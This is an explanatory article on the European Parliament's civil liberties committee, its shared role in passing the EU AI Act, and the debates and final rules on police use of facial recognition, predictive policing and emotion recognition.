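# The European Parliament's LIBE Committee, the AI Act and police use of AI

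## What is the LIBE committee, and how did it come to share control of the AI Act?

The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) is the European Parliament committee that deals with policing, borders and data protection. Parliament is the directly elected half of the European Union's legislature, and its members do most of their detailed work on laws in committees. LIBE jointly led Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, with the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which handles the rules for selling goods and services across the Union. Parliament at first assigned the proposal to IMCO alone, and LIBE got its share only after a dispute that delayed all committee work on the law by seven months.

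### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law of this kind and sends the proposal to Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member governments. Both must approve the law before it can be adopted. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, says that Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council".

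In Parliament, the responsible committee appoints one member as rapporteur. The rapporteur writes a draft report, in practice a long list of amendments to the Commission's text, and later speaks for Parliament in the negotiations. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill and negotiate its wording for the group. The groups are party families, chiefly the centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D, the liberal Renew, the Greens/EFA and The Left. Any committee member can propose further amendments. The rapporteur and shadows work these into compromises, the committee votes, and then the plenary, meaning all the members of Parliament, votes on a negotiating position. The Council adopts its own position. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree the final text, which both institutions must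 approve.

The AI Act took a little over three years to go through this procedure. According to *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's running account of the process, the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the Council set its position in December 2022 and Parliament set its own in June 2023. Trilogues lasted until December 2023, and the law was published in July 2024.

Members compete hard to become rapporteur. The role brings visibility and power, as Table.Media's *Apéro* (2021) observed during the dispute over the AI Act, and expertise often comes second when Parliament assigns reports.

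### What the Commission proposed

The Commission sorted AI systems by risk. Tudorache, who became LIBE's rapporteur, liked to describe the scheme as a pyramid. In *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, he estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of all AI would sit at the bottom and escape regulation. The next level up covers systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, which are subject only to transparency requirements.

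Most of the law deals with the next level up, high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products such as cars, lifts and medical devices. The rest belong to eight areas that the Commission listed in an annex. According to *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing by Parliament's research service, these include law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice, and biometric identification. About half the list therefore covered subjects that LIBE normally handled. A high-risk system is legal, but its provider (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) has to manage its risks, check its training data, document it, make human oversight possible and register it in an EU database.

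At the top are the uses that the law forbids outright. The Commission proposed four bans, on subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places. LIBE's members would spend the next two and a half years arguing about the last one.

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. It is called real-time RBI when the comparison happens as people walk past a camera, and post RBI when investigators run the comparison later on recorded footage. The same footage and watchlist can serve for both, but the Commission proposed to ban real-time use by police and left post RBI among the high-risk systems.

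Even the proposed ban had wide gaps. Madiega lists three purposes for which a member state could still authorise real-time RBI:

- searching for potential victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or prosecuting someone suspected of an offence on the list used for the European Arrest Warrant

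Police would also need permission from a judge or an administrative authority. The EU's data protection authorities thought this far too loose and called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public places. Home affairs ministers complained that the proposal might restrict the police too much.

### Product law or rights law

The Commission's text can be read as two kinds of law, one that would belong to IMCO and one that would belong to LIBE. Most of it follows the EU's product-safety legislation, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. Those rules put the duties mainly on the maker, who usually certifies the product without an outside check, and any product that passes may circulate freely. One aim given in the opening recital was to stop member states from restricting AI systems further unless the law allowed it. Under this model, a police force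 is a customer, or "user", of somebody's product.

The other reading starts from the person in front of the camera. The issue is then whether the state may do this to people at all, which a certificate of accuracy does not settle. For someone who objects to the police knowing who attended a demonstration, a facial recognition system that never makes a mistake is worse than one that fails half the time, even though it is an excellent product.

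The legal basis, the treaty article that gives the EU the power to act, was also ambiguous. The Commission used Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on the internal market, for nearly everything. It added Article 16, on the protection of personal data, for the rules on police use of real-time RBI. IMCO had a strong claim to the file because most of the text rested on the internal market article. LIBE's claim rested on a small part of the text and on the police, border and court systems in the annex, but that small part covered the gravest powers over individuals. Tudorache called the text a hybrid.

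Parliament first treated the AI Act as product legislation and provisionally assigned it to IMCO, which in June 2021 appointed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D group, as rapporteur. By mid-October, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), several other committees were attacking IMCO's sole leadership, Parliament had still not begun work on the proposal, and an attempt to resolve the conflict seemed only to have rekindled it. Earlier in October, the plenary had adopted a resolution on police use of AI written by LIBE, so it was hard to argue that the subject fell outside the committee's remit.

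The leaders of Parliament's political groups ended the dispute on the evening of 1 December 2021 by splitting the lead on the Act between IMCO and LIBE. According to Table.Media, the dispute had lasted seven months. Governments had already begun work on the Act in the Council, whose presidency circulated a first progress report that June. The two committees held their first joint discussion of the Act on 25 January 2022.

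Under the settlement, LIBE shared the articles on policing with the consumer-affairs committee. Parliament used its joint committee procedure, under which both committees work on one report and vote on it together, so a ban on police use of facial recognition needed support from consumer-affairs specialists as well as LIBE's members. Some committees with smaller roles did get articles of their own. A table in the law firm Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023) shows the legal affairs committee with exclusive responsibility for several articles, including the one on human oversight of high-risk systems, and the industry committee with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Seven committees were involved in all, including those that gave opinions, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation parliament wants to process dossier in a rush* (2022).

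### The two rapporteurs and their shadows

LIBE chose Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian lawyer in the Renew group, as its rapporteur. He had previously run police forces as Romania's interior minister. He told a CSIS interviewer that an article on how AI would change government first drew him to the subject, and that he pushed for a special committee on it when he entered Parliament in 2019.

That committee, on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), began work in 2020 with 33 members and Tudorache as chair. Petitjean and Fontana reported at the time, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, that the chair was part of a share-out among the three largest groups. AIDA could write only non-legislative reports. Its mandate, set out in the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, ranged from employment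 and health to tourism and defence but did not mention policing. Tudorache called AIDA a good place for legislators to educate themselves, and when the Commission's proposal arrived, he sought the job of rapporteur.

Benifei's and Tudorache's political groups seem a better guide to their views than their committees. Their statements before the first joint meeting, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) prints side by side, differed little. Benifei spoke of safety, rights and small businesses, and Tudorache of balancing fundamental rights against Europe's competitiveness. But Benifei, from the internal market committee, publicly favoured a ban on RBI in public places. Tudorache, from the civil liberties committee, described biometrics to CSIS as a long and difficult conversation still to come, and spent most of his time on innovation and the case for a central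 European regulator.

The same goes for the shadow rapporteurs, since nearly every group had one in each committee. Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, lists them all, and those of the main groups were:

| Group | In LIBE | In IMCO |
|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | Axel Voss | Deirdre Clune |
| S&D (centre-left) | Petar Vitanov | Brando Benifei, rapporteur |
| Renew (liberal) | Dragoş Tudorache, rapporteur | Svenja Hahn |
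| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky | Kim van Sparrentak |
| ECR (conservative) | Rob Rooken | Kosma Złotowski |
| The Left | Cornelia Ernst | Kateřina Konečná |

Voss, a German, had more influence than a shadow rapporteur normally has. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records that he was also the rapporteur of the legal affairs committee. That role gave him a say in the articles that only that committee handled.

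### The draft report of April 2022

Tudorache and Benifei published their joint draft report on 20 April 2022, a year after the Commission's proposal. It was 161 pages long and contained 309 amendments. In the explanatory statement at the end, they write that the report contains the points on which they "could easily agree" (European Parliament, 2022).

One of those points was a new ban on predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The rapporteurs argued that a liberal society cannot use technology in ways that violate the presumption of innocence. The ban was partial (Computer Weekly, *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*), but Tudorache still expected an ideological fight over it.

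The draft also dealt with police forces as users of AI. Public authorities would have to register their use of high-risk systems in the EU database and include a summary of a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is a written study of how the system may affect people's rights. People would have to be told when a high-risk system listed in the annex helped to make a decision about them. The rapporteurs also changed the text on the regulation's legal basis. They deleted the passage that limited Article 16 to real-time RBI and added a recital basing the whole regulation on data protection as well as the internal market, which in effect put the December settlement between the committees into the opening of the law.

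The draft report did not address RBI. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, criticised this omission in *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, but was hopeful because Benifei and many of the shadow rapporteurs supported a full ban. Given how the rapporteurs described their report, they most likely could not easily agree on RBI and left it for the political groups to argue over.

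When the rapporteurs presented the draft on 11 May, several S&D members announced amendments to ban biometric recognition in public places, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. The two EPP shadow rapporteurs raised other issues. Voss spoke about not hindering the development of AI, and Clune about definitions that industry and academics found hard to interpret. By 30 June members had tabled some 3,000 amendments, Agence Europe reported, about ten times as many as the rapporteurs' own. The committees had planned to vote at the end of November 2022 but did not vote until May 2023. Because the EPP opposed the ban on biometric identification, the rapporteurs kept it out of their compromise and left it to a separate vote.

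### The same dispute again in 2025

Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (October 2022) opened with the months lost in 2021 as the example of what should not happen again.

Parliament's committees had another, smaller dispute over who should lead after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. This time it took four weeks to settle. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, reported on 17 December that Parliament had confirmed IMCO and LIBE as joint leads, with substantive work unlikely before late January. IMCO's rapporteur was Arba Kokalari. LIBE again chose a member of Renew, Michael McNamara of Ireland, who already co-chaired the two committees' working group on the Act's implementation, according to Duball in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus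 rapporteur*. The EPP's shadow rapporteur in LIBE was again Axel Voss, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

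## What did the committee ask for on police AI in 2021?

In 2021 LIBE called on the EU to ban biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public places, and to halt police use of facial recognition to identify people until the technology and the law met a list of conditions. It also opposed using AI to predict who will commit crimes. It made these demands in an own-initiative report, which a committee writes without a proposal from the Commission. Such a report becomes a resolution if the plenary adopts it. After the vote, the resolution stated Parliament's view but was not binding, so police forces did not have to stop using any system and the Commission did not have to change its proposal for the AI Act.

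### The report and its votes

The rapporteur was Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian S&D member who later followed the AI Act for his group in LIBE. His report was under way long before the Commission proposed the Act. LIBE held a hearing in February 2020, and that July its members tabled 204 amendments, according to Parltrack, a website that records Parliament's documents and votes. The committee adopted the report on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Paulic's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*.

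Parliament debated the text in plenary on 4 October. The next day members rejected three EPP amendments and passed the whole text by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The adopted text is dated 6 October. S&D, Renew and the Greens/EFA voted for it without exception, and the EPP voted against it with seven exceptions, according to Rogal (2021) in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*. The result showed the groups that backed the text that they could win a vote on police AI without the EPP, the largest group in Parliament.

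### The demands

The European Parliament's 2021 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, accepts police AI in principle. Recital H lists money laundering, terrorist financing and online child abuse among the crimes that AI could help fight, and in paragraph 5 members praised software that helps courts search case law. The restrictions come in later paragraphs.

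In paragraph 16 Parliament called for a ban on AI "for proposing judicial decisions". Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who was shadow rapporteur for the Greens/EFA, had proposed an amendment to ban any use of AI to assist judicial systems, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2016(INI)*. Under the adopted wording, a judge could still use AI to find precedents but not to suggest a sentence.

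Under paragraph 17, police and courts should buy only tools whose algorithms and logic they and independent auditors can inspect, and vendors should not be able to block inspection by calling the tools proprietary. One reason is that defendants can hardly contest a match in court if nobody may examine how the software produced it. Breyer had asked for open-source software, but the final text recommends it only "where possible".

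In paragraph 20, the committee asked for a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment before any police force or court deploys an AI system. Members wanted civil society to take part and authorities to publish the results, as far as possible, before deployment. The AI Act now contains a version of this duty. In paragraph 21, they also asked for regular audits by an independent authority, with the findings in public registers.

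Paragraph 28 concerns Clearview AI, an American company that had collected more than three billion pictures from social networks and other websites, including pictures of EU citizens, and sold police a tool for searching them by face. Parliament called the collection illegal. It asked member states to make their police disclose whether they used Clearview or anything like it, and called for a ban on private facial recognition databases in law enforcement. Sweden's data protection authority had already fined the Swedish police in February 2021 for using the service unlawfully.

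Parliament was more cautious about the police's own databases. Under the Prüm system, EU police forces search one another's DNA and fingerprint records, and the Commission was studying whether to add facial images. In paragraph 29, members urged the Commission not to add them without solid scientific evidence of how reliable face matching is compared with DNA and fingerprints. The EU later added facial images in the law known as Prüm II. In paragraph 32, members backed a ban, recommended by the Commission's expert group, on using AI to score people on a mass scale.

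The remaining demands, on predicting crime and on recognising faces, were the ones that the EPP tried to amend.

### What Parliament said about faces

Many accounts of the vote misreport Parliament's call for a moratorium on facial recognition as a call for a permanent ban. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) makes this error in its headline. The error most likely came from Parliament's own press release, *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*, which describes a permanent ban on automated recognition of individuals in public spaces but also correctly quotes Vitanov as calling for a moratorium.

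Three paragraphs of the resolution deal with the subject:

- **Paragraph 26** asks for a permanent prohibition on automated recognition in public places of "other human features, such as gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice". It follows a paragraph about facial recognition, so "other" means other than faces. Pingen (2021), in *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing*, left that word out of her summary, and without it the ban appears to cover everything.
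- **Paragraph 27** asks for a moratorium on police facial recognition systems that identify people, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. The moratorium would last until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, the results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards and oversight, and there was empirical evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate.
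- **Paragraph 31** asks for a ban on any biometric processing for law enforcement, facial images included, "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces".

Paragraph 27 is weaker than a ban because it can end. It is also wider than the headlines suggested. It does not mention public places, so it would apply to a detective who runs a photograph against a database of past offenders. Paragraph 31 has no end date, but Parliament did not define mass surveillance. Cameras that scan everyone in a railway station all year would presumably count as mass surveillance, but a single camera at a stadium gate for an afternoon might not.

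One of the July 2020 amendments called for a permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces, schools and health care premises, with a moratorium only for semi-public places such as airports. LIBE did not adopt it.

### Would most alerts be false?

The resolution's best technical argument is about base rates. Members wrote in Recital M that even a small false positive rate can result in false alerts "outnumbering correct alerts by ..." when police use an algorithm routinely.

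Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a police watchlist. If the system recognises 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 9 of the 10 and about 100 other people. An alert then has roughly a one in twelve chance of being correct, even though the system correctly ignores 99.9% of people who are not on the list.

So the recital is right, and the example also explains a figure that campaigners often used. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* gives error rates of "up to 99%". That is believable as the share of alerts that are false, which is about 92% in the example, but not as the share of faces that a system gets wrong.

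False alerts can also be unevenly distributed. In paragraph 9, members pointed out that many systems misidentify ethnic minorities, women, children and the elderly more often. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 0.5% for a tenth of the crowd and 0.1% for the rest, that tenth would receive more than a third of the false alerts.

But the argument depends on the false-alarm rate. If that rate fell to 0.001%, the same crowd would produce about one false alert and nine true ones. Operators can also require a closer match before the system raises an alert, although it will then miss more wanted people. The harm also depends on how officers respond to an alert, since an officer who compares two photographs and moves on does much less damage than one who makes an arrest. I therefore think recital M is a good reason for the moratorium in paragraph 27, which better technology could end, but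 a poor reason for the ban in paragraph 31.

### The evidence against predictive policing

Paragraph 24 rests on weaker evidence. Members wrote that predictive policing can find patterns and correlations but cannot establish causes or reliably predict what an individual will do. As support, they cited a LIBE delegation's visit to the United States in February 2020. The police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the delegation that they had phased out their predictive policing programmes and turned to community policing. Members added that this had led to a decline in crime rates.

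Two police forces explained their own decisions to visiting politicians, which is not an evaluation, and the resolution gives no crime figures. It also infers a cause from a correlation in its claim about community policing, though the same paragraph criticises the software for this.

The evidence also changed during drafting. Breyer's amendment of July 2020 cited audits in Chicago and Los Angeles as proof of "discriminatory impact and practical failure", and cited the New York and Cambridge police only for a lack of effectiveness. The adopted paragraph still mentions audits in several cities, but it cites what the New York and Cambridge police told the delegation as the source for all three failings.

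Later research is mixed. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, an American news outlet, compared 23,631 predictions made for the police of Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes later reported there and found that fewer than 100 matched. But Rotaru and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022 that their model could forecast crime in small areas of Chicago a week ahead with about 90% accuracy on their measure. Both studies tested forecasts of where crime would happen, whereas paragraph 24 is mainly about forecasts of who will commit it. In the best-known test of forecasts about people, RAND researchers found in 2016 that those on a Chicago police list of people at risk of gun violence were as likely to become victims as similar people not on it, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

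Parliament also had an objection that does not depend on the accuracy of forecasts. Members wrote in recital Q that modern criminal law reacts to an offence after someone has committed it and does not treat everyone as a potential danger. Even a correct forecast would lead the police to treat people differently for something they had not done.

### The EPP's case

The EPP wanted conditions instead of bans. Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* describes its three amendments. The first would have let police use predictive systems with "the utmost caution" and safeguards against bias. The second would have replaced the moratorium on facial recognition with a call for better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight. The third would have allowed AI-enabled mass surveillance where strictly necessary for very specific objectives, with a judge's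 prior approval and limits on time and place. The exceptions in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act had a similar structure.

Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian EPP member, argued in the debate that organised crime, terrorism, child abuse and money laundering had moved online and that police needed tools to follow them. He said he did not want to give the police carte blanche, but that it was too easy to call for bans without considering the work of officers on the ground. Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, took a similar view. She credited smart digital technology with the quick arrest that July of the suspected killers of Peter R. de Vries, a Dutch crime journalist.

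Much of this was compatible with the resolution, which let police use AI to trace money or sift seized files. The EPP has a stronger case against the moratorium. Paragraph 27 makes an exception only for victims, so police with a video of child abuse could have used facial recognition to identify the child but not the abuser. Requiring a judge's approval in each case, as the EPP proposed for surveillance, would deal with that problem better than a general halt.

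Its case is weaker on cameras in public places, because a judge can limit whom the police look for, but the system still has to scan everyone who walks past.

Some MEPs who voted for the resolution did not share the campaigners' distrust of the technology. Dragoş Tudorache, soon to be LIBE's rapporteur on the AI Act, told the plenary that AI could help reduce prejudice in policing and that Europe should invest in it "until it is good enough to serve our values" (Mangin, *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*).

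### Where the demands came from

The point about scanning everybody is central to *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. They published their opinion on the AI Act proposal on 18 June 2021, eleven days before LIBE voted. They argued that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the cameras all the time, and that identifying protesters later from recordings could deter people from protesting, just as live identification could. They also wanted to ban AI that assesses a person's risk of offending, because they said that having a computer classify someone's future behaviour violates human dignity.

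Paragraph 26 of the resolution looks like a partial copy of this opinion. The authorities wanted a general ban on recognition "of faces but also of gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes". LIBE's list has gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice in the same order, but not faces. The committee seems to have adopted the authorities' ban but removed facial recognition, which mattered most to the police.

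Most of the other demands were older than the opinion. The amendments of July 2020 covered crime prediction, mass scoring, Clearview and the Prüm system. In June 2020, in the legal affairs committee, Breyer had proposed the core of paragraph 31, the ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance.

That was also before Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by European civil society groups against biometric mass surveillance, began collecting signatures for a European citizens' initiative. The Commission must respond to such a petition if a million people sign it. The campaign had just over 60,000 signatures by the time of the plenary vote, and it closed in 2022 far short of the million. It probably had more influence through its organising than through the number of people who signed. On the day of the debate, EDRi and 39 other groups published an open letter asking members to reject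 the three EPP amendments, which they did.

Paragraph 31 also names iBorderCtrl, a "smart lie-detection system" for travellers funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. Before the trip, a traveller answered a computer's questions in front of a webcam while software analysed 38 tiny facial movements for signs of deceit. The project ran tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Members expressed strong concern and asked the Commission to stop funding biometric research likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance. They did not adopt an amendment to ban emotion recognition in policing and border control, and noted only that its scientific validity was contested.

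Breyer was meanwhile trying to find out how the project had passed its ethical checks. The EU agency that managed the grant had refused him many of the documents, and he sued it in 2019. In December 2021, ten weeks after the resolution, the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. The agency had to reconsider access to documents on general ethical and legal questions, but could withhold details of the technology to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer appealed to get the rest, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023.

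## Which police uses of AI did Parliament vote to ban, and what did governments win back?

In June 2023, Parliament voted to ban all live facial recognition in public places. It also voted to ban most predictive policing, emotion recognition by police and border guards, sorting people by sensitive traits such as race, and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. That December, governments won exceptions that let police use live facial recognition. They also got police and border guards exempted from the ban on emotion recognition, and narrowed the ban on predictive policing to systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban on face scraping stayed almost unchanged.

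### The votes of May and June 2023

LIBE and IMCO adopted their joint report on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's press release from that day, *AI Act*, gives the vote as 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, but its official record, *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), lists only 83 members in favour. Four of the seven opponents came from The Left. Another was Arba Kokalari of the EPP, who later became IMCO's rapporteur on the AI omnibus.

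Most of the EPP voted for the report, though the group opposed its ban on RBI. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reports that the ban passed in a separate vote by 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions, a wider margin than the rapporteurs had expected. The EPP cast 29 votes on the whole report that day, so most of the group cannot have been among the 10 votes against the ban.

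The EPP had also won a concession letting police search recorded footage with a court's permission, so other groups were surprised when it tabled amendments in June to restore the Commission's exceptions for live RBI. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that in the plenary debate, Geoffroy Didier of the EPP accused the left and centre groups of putting ideology before safety. Petar Vitanov, who had written the 2021 resolution, replied that people who wanted to hide would succeed and innocent people would suffer the consequences. His point is reasonable for criminals who expect cameras, but it does not answer the EPP's example of a missing person, who may not be hiding.

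On 14 June the plenary rejected the EPP's amendments and adopted Parliament's position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported. The bans on biometric surveillance had much narrower support, with majorities of 38 to 94 members in separate votes, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023).

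Parliament rejected a ban on automated behavioural surveillance by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). Such surveillance uses software to watch a video feed for unusual conduct without identifying anyone. Members also rejected amendments to strengthen the fundamental rights impact assessment and amendments against "digital pushbacks", the use of AI to help turn migrants away at the border. EDRi had campaigned for all of these measures.

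### What changed between the three texts

The table compares the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The first two are from the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), where they appear side by side, and the text of the final law is from the Future of Life Institute's copy.

| Use | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
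|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI in public places | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned for everyone, no exceptions | Banned for police, with three exceptions and a shorter list of crimes |
| Post RBI | High-risk | Banned, except for targeted police searches over a serious crime, with a court's permission | High-risk; police need permission for some searches |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | Banned if based on profiling, personality traits, location or past offences | Banned if it predicts a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits; otherwise high-risk |
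| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people, with an exemption for police | Banned for sensitive or protected traits | Banned for inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with a disputed clause on police |
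| Face scraping | No specific rule | Banned if untargeted | Banned if untargeted |

The ban on predictive policing applies only to predictions based "solely" on a person's profile, so a system that also weighs other facts falls outside it. The ban also does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Systems that assess past criminal behaviour, which Parliament had wanted to ban, appear in the high-risk list that Springlex (2024) reproduces. Because the ban covers only predictions about individuals, police may still use software to forecast which streets will have burglaries.

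### The December 2023 trilogue

The last round of negotiations began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended shortly before midnight on Friday, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe judged that Parliament had won the first part, on general-purpose AI, and the Council had won the second, on policing.

General-purpose models, such as GPT-4, can do many different tasks. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for their developers instead of binding rules. Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the codes became a way to help developers comply. All developers must document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the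 models secure. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published a leaked proposal that the Council had presented during the talks. Comparing it with the final Act shows how much the Council obtained on policing. The Council wanted to ban emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, and the Act uses almost the same wording. It wanted three exceptions for live RBI, and the Act has three very similar ones. It also wanted to treat post RBI as high-risk instead of banning it, and the Act does so with some added limits.

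Parliament's negotiators got better terms on several details. The Council's text would have let police start using live remote biometric identification (RBI) in an emergency and ask for permission up to 48 hours later, while the Act allows only 24 hours. Computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods were removed from the list of offences. The Council's proposal on predictive policing was especially weak because it would only have stopped police from opening an investigation into someone solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without meaningful human assessment. The final ban covers making the prediction itself and selling software for that purpose.

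The Act is looser than the Council's leaked proposal on who can give permission. The proposal required permission from a judicial authority, but the Act also accepts it from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

Parliament's side was reportedly divided. According to Henning, who relied on Euractiv's reporting, LIBE's rapporteur, Tudorache, seems to have supported the Council's demands at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the S&D group. Her party governed Spain, which was chairing the Council and wanted a deal. Benifei, Tudorache's counterpart from the internal market committee, opposed the demands, and Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

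Minutes of meetings between the governments' ambassadors show that several governments besides France wanted weaker bans. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents for Investigate Europe, a team of investigative journalists. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing an important tool in October 2023, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland opposed a complete ban a month later. France, Italy, Hungary and several others wanted to allow live RBI for more crimes. Greece wanted to exempt prisons and border zones from any ban. An official who took part said that negotiators were exhausted when they started on the prohibitions at 6am, after a night of talks.

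France also asked to keep the option of searching for people who display a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, when they are involved in violent extremism or pose a terrorist risk. This led to the disputed clause on biometric categorisation, a sentence after the ban that exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues read this as a general exemption for police, but it can also be read as exempting only the sorting of datasets that police already hold lawfully. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models turn the article into logical rules. The models disagreed about whether police could categorise people by race, and Vernie and Grabmair note that legal commentators do too.

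LIBE and IMCO approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, Agence Europe reported. The plenary approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### When may police use live facial recognition?

A police force that wants to use real-time RBI in a public place has to meet a series of conditions in Article 5 of the Act:

1. Its country must have passed a law that allows such use and sets out the procedure. The government has to notify the Commission of the rules within 30 days of adopting them. It may allow only some of the permitted aims, adopt stricter rules or allow nothing at all.
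2. The police must have one of three aims. They may search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. Or they may locate or identify a suspect in a listed crime.
3. For suspects, the crime must be one of 16 types and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. The list in Future of Life Institute's *Annex II* includes terrorism, murder, rape and drug trafficking, but also environmental crime. The Commission had proposed the 32 types on the European Arrest Warrant list and a threshold of three years.
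4. The police must be looking for a specific person, and may use the system only to confirm that person's identity.
5. They must have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment and registered the system in the EU database. In an emergency they may register it later, but they may not postpone the assessment.
6. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, and limit it to the necessary time, place and people. In an emergency, police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.
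7. The police must notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the data protection authority of each use. Nobody may take a decision that harms a person legally on the basis of the system's output alone.

Patrick Breyer had argued before the negotiations that exceptions of this kind would in effect remove the ban because, as the data protection authorities had also pointed out in 2021, the police are always looking for somebody. He added that governments use such exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer who is very critical of governments' use of algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that it is wrong to conclude that a practice is allowed because an exception exists for it. National constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights.

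Ekker is right about the law. An exception to a ban leaves a practice's legal status as it was before the ban, and the Act expressly lets each country decide whether to pass a law allowing live RBI. In a country without such a law, the police may not use live RBI even to look for a kidnapped child. But Breyer's point is about politics, and Ekker's reply does not answer it. A government that wants live RBI can now copy the aims, crimes and safeguards from an EU regulation and tell its parliament that Europe has already approved them. Under the European Parliament's 2023 text, it could not have passed such a law.

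The Act's restrictions on biometric searches of recorded footage are weaker. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person need permission, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. That probably exempts the most common use, in which a detective tries to identify an unknown robber from a picture. According to Parliament's press release on the deal, searches of recorded footage would be limited to serious crimes, but Article 26 of the Act covers any criminal offence.

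### National security, impact assessments and borders

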